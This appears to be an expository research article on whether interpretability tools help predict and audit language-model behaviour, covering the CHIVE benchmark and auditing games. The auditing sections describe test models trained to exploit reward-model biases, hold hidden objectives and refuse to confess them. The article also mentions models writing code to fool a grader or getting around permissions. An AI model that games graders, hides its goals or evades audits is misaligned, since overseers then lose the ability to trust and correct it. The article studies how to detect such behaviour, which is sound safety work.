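In the main test, a predictor agent receives the transcript and a claim, then estimates the probability that the claim is true. It can call one tool up to five times. The tool is an activation oracle, which answers questions about activations; an NLA, which describes them in sentences; or a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which lists their labelled features. The predictor can't edit the prompt or the activations, because that would amount to running the experiment.

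The table gives results for 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B. The score works like AxBench's detection score, so 0.5 is guessing.

| What the predictor could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

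No tool improved any predictor's score, and two of them made Gemini's much worse. Karvonen and colleagues found no improvement on a second target model, Qwen3-8B, either. Varying the number of tool calls and the number of tokens per call didn't help, and neither did having Claude Fable 5 spend a night working on the prompts and settings for each tool.

Nobody knows the highest possible score, since some outcomes may be unpredictable without running the experiment. A useful tool may therefore have less room to improve on 0.81 than it seems.

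### Cause and effect without the link

The predictors took the tools' output into account. In the randomNum case, the NLA's description was that the model was "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which suggested the right answer. In another case, Gemma wrongly explained some decompiled code as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation. The NLA's descriptions repeatedly mentioned optimisation but never decompilers, so the predictor correctly concluded that Gemma would make the same mistake without the decompiler context.

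Other readouts led to wrong predictions. In one case, a user asked about streamers' goals on Twitch without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up "xqc", a name it had copied from a default setting in an unrelated tool. The NLA readout described the model as listing famous streamers. Because xqc is a famous streamer, the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference.

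The tools' output usually included both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but both were already in the transcript. The output almost never indicated that this part of the prompt caused the behaviour. Among 479 true claims, the NLA descriptions that the predictor read included the causal link for only three (0.6%). Reading the descriptions for every token in the transcript would have raised this to 1.2%.

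This shouldn't be very surprising. "The parameter names cause the error" is a statement about what Gemma would do with different names, and a name can mislead Gemma without Gemma representing that it is being misled. Karvonen and colleagues leave open whether better tools could extract such information from activations or whether activations lack it, in which case researchers would need to study the weights or circuits.

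Missing information also biased the predictions. When the NLA changed the predictor's answer, the change was towards "no effect" more than 80% of the time. Accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. When a description didn't mention a possible cause, the predictor may have treated the omission as evidence against that cause.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* reports a similar split. An activation oracle's answers helped a monitor identify what an activation contained, but at one layer the monitor given those answers scored slightly below the baseline on the part of the test about how that content was used.

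### From prompt edits to activation edits

CHIVE edits prompts, so its results apply to activation edits only by inference. Renaming a parameter can change the activations at every layer and every later token, while a steering vector is often added at a single layer. A readout could be useless for predicting the effects of prompt edits and still help with activation edits. The Jacobian lens, which CHIVE didn't test, gave some indication of which concept swaps would fail. But anyone choosing an activation edit also needs to know what causes the behaviour, and the tools CHIVE tested failed to supply that information.

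In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) connected the two kinds of edit. They asked models to judge ethical dilemmas, with or without a suggestion in the prompt that the author was in the wrong. They then trained a small module to edit the residual stream at the middle layer so that the model would behave as if someone had added or removed the suggestion.

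On an 8-billion-weight DeepSeek model, a module trained to match the next-token probabilities closed 47.8% of the gap between the two conditions. A module trained to match the activations closed only 20.4%, and on a small Gemma 4 model this kind of module widened the gap. An edit can therefore bring an activation closer to its target without bringing the behaviour closer. Much of the suggestion's influence passed through the question's wording and through filler such as indents and line breaks, which a person choosing tokens to inspect would probably skip.

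### Success in auditing games

The same kinds of tools have done better in auditing games, where researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour and an auditor tries to find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective with techniques that included SAEs. In the activation oracle paper, models had learned not to say a secret word, and Karvonen and colleagues recovered it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

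Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the AI graders used in training. The model did odd things, such as adding chocolate to recipes. Agents with an NLA could work out the common motive behind these behaviours without seeing the training data, while SAEs didn't reliably help. The layer mattered, because the output of an NLA at a later layer mentioned individual biases but never reward models.

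In these games, an auditor can use a simpler strategy of looking for anything in the readout that the prompt doesn't explain, because the secret word appears nowhere in the prompt. That strategy works less well on CHIVE's cases, where the cause is usually visible in the prompt alongside many other possible causes.

Even in auditing games, the tools don't always help. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. They trained some on example conversations and others on documents describing the behaviour. They then trained all of them not to confess, using a weaker or a stronger method.

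Tools that read or edit activations raised an AI investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with the weaker method. They made almost no difference on conversation-trained models with the weaker method, and lowered success by 3 to 4 percentage points on models with the stronger method. The best tool overall generated many varied openings for the model to continue, without using its activations, and raised success across all the models from 35.5% to 58.0%.

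One behaviour in *AuditBench* was a bias against AI regulation. On one version of the model, an investigator that could only chat found this bias in 1 of 16 runs. Adding an SAE raised this to 8, and adding an activation oracle raised it to 14. The SAE showed features related to AI governance, so the investigator asked the model about AI policy until its answers showed the bias. CHIVE's predictors had no way to follow up a lead by questioning the model.

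### How the test model was made

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) found that success in such tests depends heavily on how researchers train the hidden behaviour. They used seven training methods to give small models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They matched how often the models showed each quirk, so that none would be easier to find just because it was stronger.

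The tools' success still varied widely, and which training method was easiest to detect differed from quirk to quirk. The clearest pattern was that quirks were harder to identify after distillation, in which a fresh model learns the quirk from another model's outputs. With activation oracles, an investigator identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in directly trained models but only 16.3% of the time in distilled ones. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that unnatural training texts leave traces that the tools detect, and that distilled models don't inherit these traces. The strongest results also generally required comparing the model with its original version, which auditors of real models often can't do.

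Clumsily trained test models can make a tool look worse than it is, as well as better. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 19 of these small models and found that the logit lens revealed more about the quirk in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76).

### What this means for safety audits

Anthropic uses these tools in the safety reports it publishes with new models. In a summary of the CHIVE work, Karvonen and colleagues explain why the tools might be more useful in those reports than they were on CHIVE. Most of CHIVE's behaviours are simple mistakes or odd choices, while more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have a clearer internal representation. Auditors can also concentrate on unusually specific or surprising readouts, and they often want to know what the model believed,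 which isn't always a question about causes.

Claims about what a model believes often imply claims about what caused its behaviour. If an audit finds that a model regarded getting around its permissions as legitimate, that is reassuring only if the model wouldn't have got around them without that belief. Karvonen and colleagues think auditors should treat causal claims from these tools as "suggestive evidence" and confirm them with experiments where possible.

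The tools add less than they seem to when they suggest hypotheses that a language model would have guessed anyway. This matters because people often defend the tools as a source of hypotheses for other methods to test. Karvonen and colleagues checked four published examples in which an NLA had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. Given only a description of the behaviour, older Claude models named the cause within their first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The researchers already knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier.

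### Training a model to predict itself

CHIVE's experiments can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models, one on about 37,000 claims about its own behaviour and the other on about 40,000. In each example, the model saw one of its own conversations and had to say whether a particular edit to the prompt would have changed its response.

The training carried over to a different test, in which a user gave an opinion about who was at fault in a dispute. The researchers asked each model whether its answer would change without that opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered yes. Afterwards, it answered yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9% of those where it hadn't. The larger model, with 397 billion weights, improved at ranking the cases but still answered yes in only 11% of those where the opinion had mattered. On new CHIVE claims,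 both models scored within 0.03 of Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts.

Training models to explain their behaviour in their own words worked less well. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

The trained models don't seem to be introspecting. When the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same data about Qwen3-8B, it predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the reverse was also true. This is discouraging for getting models to report on their own internals, but useful for studying a frozen model, because a second model can learn to make the predictions while the first stays unchanged.

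The same approach might work for activation edits. Researchers could run thousands of edits, record the outcomes, and train a model to predict the outcomes of new ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues similarly suggest that future verbalisers could learn not only to describe activations but also to predict the results of replacing them.
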